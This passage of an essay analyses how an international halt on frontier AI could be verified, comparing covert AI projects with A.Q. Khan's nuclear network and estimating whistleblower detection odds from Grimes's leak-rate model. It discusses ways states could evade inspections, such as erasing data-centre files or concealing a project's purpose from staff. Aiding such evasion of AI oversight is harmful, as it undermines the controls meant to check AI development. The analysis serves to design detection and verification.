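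There are few AI researchers, so they are easier to track than small clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics and checking where they work now. Such checks might have helped with Khan, whose move from FDO to a Pakistani laboratory was a strong clue. But a halt would put many AI researchers out of work at once, so in the first few years, someone who had joined a secret project might look like any other researcher who had changed careers or returned to their home country. A project with a stolen model that could do some of the research would also need to recruit fewer people.

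### Suppliers, insiders and intelligence in the proposals

New chips are much easier to control than centrifuge parts were. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processor chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Khan's buyers could choose among hundreds of firms. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and count broken and surplus chips as working ones until they have certified their destruction. A similar rule for centrifuges might have made it harder for Khan to sell Pakistan's old P-1s.

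The chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 1,000 clusters of 100 chips. Governments would have to trace the chips through old sales records, repair shops and undercover purchases, and would probably never find some of them.

The draft would give insiders much more protection than Frits Veerman had. They could report anonymously to an international body, any secrecy agreement that forbade them to report would be canceled, and they and their families would be offered asylum. Veerman had to take his complaints mostly to the company they were about. Scher also suggests rewards, and points to an American program for reporting financial fraud that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He and his colleagues were more hesitant about rewards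 in an earlier draft, because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own country.

These protections would help only people who wanted to report. Scher and colleagues expect some staff on a secret project to come forward because they fear the technology. That is plausible, but many of Pakistan's scientists thought a bomb would protect their country from India, even though they too had reason to fear nuclear weapons. A government could tell its AI researchers that a rival was cheating and that their work was the only defence.

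Scher reviews 28 ways to find covert projects and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the most effective. The draft agreement relies on them much as the IAEA does. Its technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each run their own investigations, but no country would be obliged to spy for the coalition.

A country could then request a challenge inspection, a visit to any suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. This could fail in at least two ways. The host could erase a large data centre's files within a day, even though it couldn't remove the data centre itself. The council that approves inspections must also be unanimous, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The treaty on chemical weapons gives its members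 a similar right and lets no country refuse an inspection, but Scher notes that no member has ever used that right.

### The chance that somebody reports it

Suppose a secret project employs 500 people for three years, and each person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it over those 1,500 person-years is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 78 percent.

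But officials may not believe the report, or may believe it and do nothing, as the United States largely did about Kahuta in the 1980s. If they believe it half the time and act on it half of those times, the chance that they act falls to a quarter of 78 percent, or about 19 percent.

This estimate assumes that all reports succeed or fail together. If officials judged each one independently, the chance of action would be about 31 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to Veerman's experience, because most of his warnings went to the same company, which had the same reasons to ignore each one.

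The 0.1 percent is an invented number. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real one. He wanted to show that a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart, and he took his leak rates from three secrets that did come out:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it.
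- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after a cure was available.
- Unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which came out six years after the bureau knew of the problem.

For each secret, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to a yearly rate of exposure per person. Here is what his rates would mean for the project with 500 people.

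| Source of the rate | Yearly chance per person | Chance within three years | Time until an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.1 percent | 78 percent | 1.4 years |
| FBI forensics | 0.0245 percent | 31 percent | 5.7 years |
| Tuskegee study | 0.0004 percent | 0.6 percent | About 330 years |
| PRISM | 0.0004 percent | 0.6 percent | About 340 years |

The invented rate is about 240 times Grimes's lowest rate. At the PRISM or Tuskegee rate, a government would be foolish to rely on whistleblowers to find a project of this size.

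Grimes, however, based his rates on how long secrets took to become public, so they already include the chance that people believed the leak and acted on it. We should therefore compare his results with the 19 percent in the first example, without dividing them by four again. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors before the scandal came out, so the rate of reporting was much higher than the rate of exposure.

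His lowest rates are also low partly because he deliberately used high head counts. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, although far fewer probably knew about the program. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be 30 times higher, and the project with 500 people would have about a 17 percent chance of exposure in three years. But he could study only secrets that came out, which biases his rates upward. Grimes thinks his high head counts more than make up for this. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets were never exposed.

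All three secrets also came out in the United States, where a whistleblower can go to a newspaper. Someone in a closed laboratory under an authoritarian government has fewer people to tell and would risk much more by telling them.

The weakest part of the calculation is that it multiplies the chances as if each person decided independently. A later paper that uses the same model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak tomorrow does not depend on what happened yesterday. But colleagues influence one another. Several might report at once after a frightening experiment, or stay silent after the first person to report is arrested.

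Staff on a secret project also have a lot in common, since the same security officers choose and watch them. Suppose half of these projects pick people so carefully that nobody ever reports, while in the other half each person has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting per year. The average is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of a report within three years falls from 78 to about 48 percent.

The number of people on the payroll can also be misleading, because people who don't know a project's purpose have nothing to report. The staff at the Malaysian factory apparently suspected nothing. The leaders of a covert AI project could similarly tell their technicians that the work was for a lawful service.

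Grimes leaves out discovery by outsiders, which played a large part in exposing Khan's network. American and British agencies watched purchases and shipments, and the CIA probably recruited Urs Tinner instead of waiting for someone to volunteer. An agency that can pay and threaten people can raise the leak rate a great deal, but it first has to know whom to approach. Western governments had known about Khan's suppliers for years, but they might not know who works on a new AI project.

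### Did Khan's secrecy fail?

The case supports two opposite readings. On the first, secrecy failed. The United States knew about Kahuta within three years, and British and American agencies were following the network closely by 2000. Libya lost its whole program, and Iran could not keep Natanz hidden. Khan had the protection of a state, suppliers with strong reasons to keep quiet, and centrifuges that are very hard to see from the air. He still could not keep his business secret, which suggests that the organisers of a covert AI project should expect to be caught too.

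On the second reading, secrecy lasted long enough. Pakistan made enough uranium for a weapon even after others knew about Kahuta. Iran had 15 years between its first purchase and the exposure of Natanz, and by then its engineers could carry on without Khan. North Korea finished its centrifuge hall years after the network had collapsed.

Which reading fits AI better depends mainly on how long a secret project would need. If we use the invented 0.1 percent again and assume officials judge each report afresh, the chance that they act is about 12 percent after one year, 31 percent after three and 71 percent after ten. Pakistan took about a decade after Khan's return to produce enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments plenty of time to find out and argue about what to do. A project that starts with a stolen model might need much less time, so the second reading is probably safer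 for governments to plan around.

That could change if the research turns out to need large experiments. A project that had to test its ideas at full scale would take longer and need a much bigger cluster. Satellites and sales records would be more likely to reveal it.
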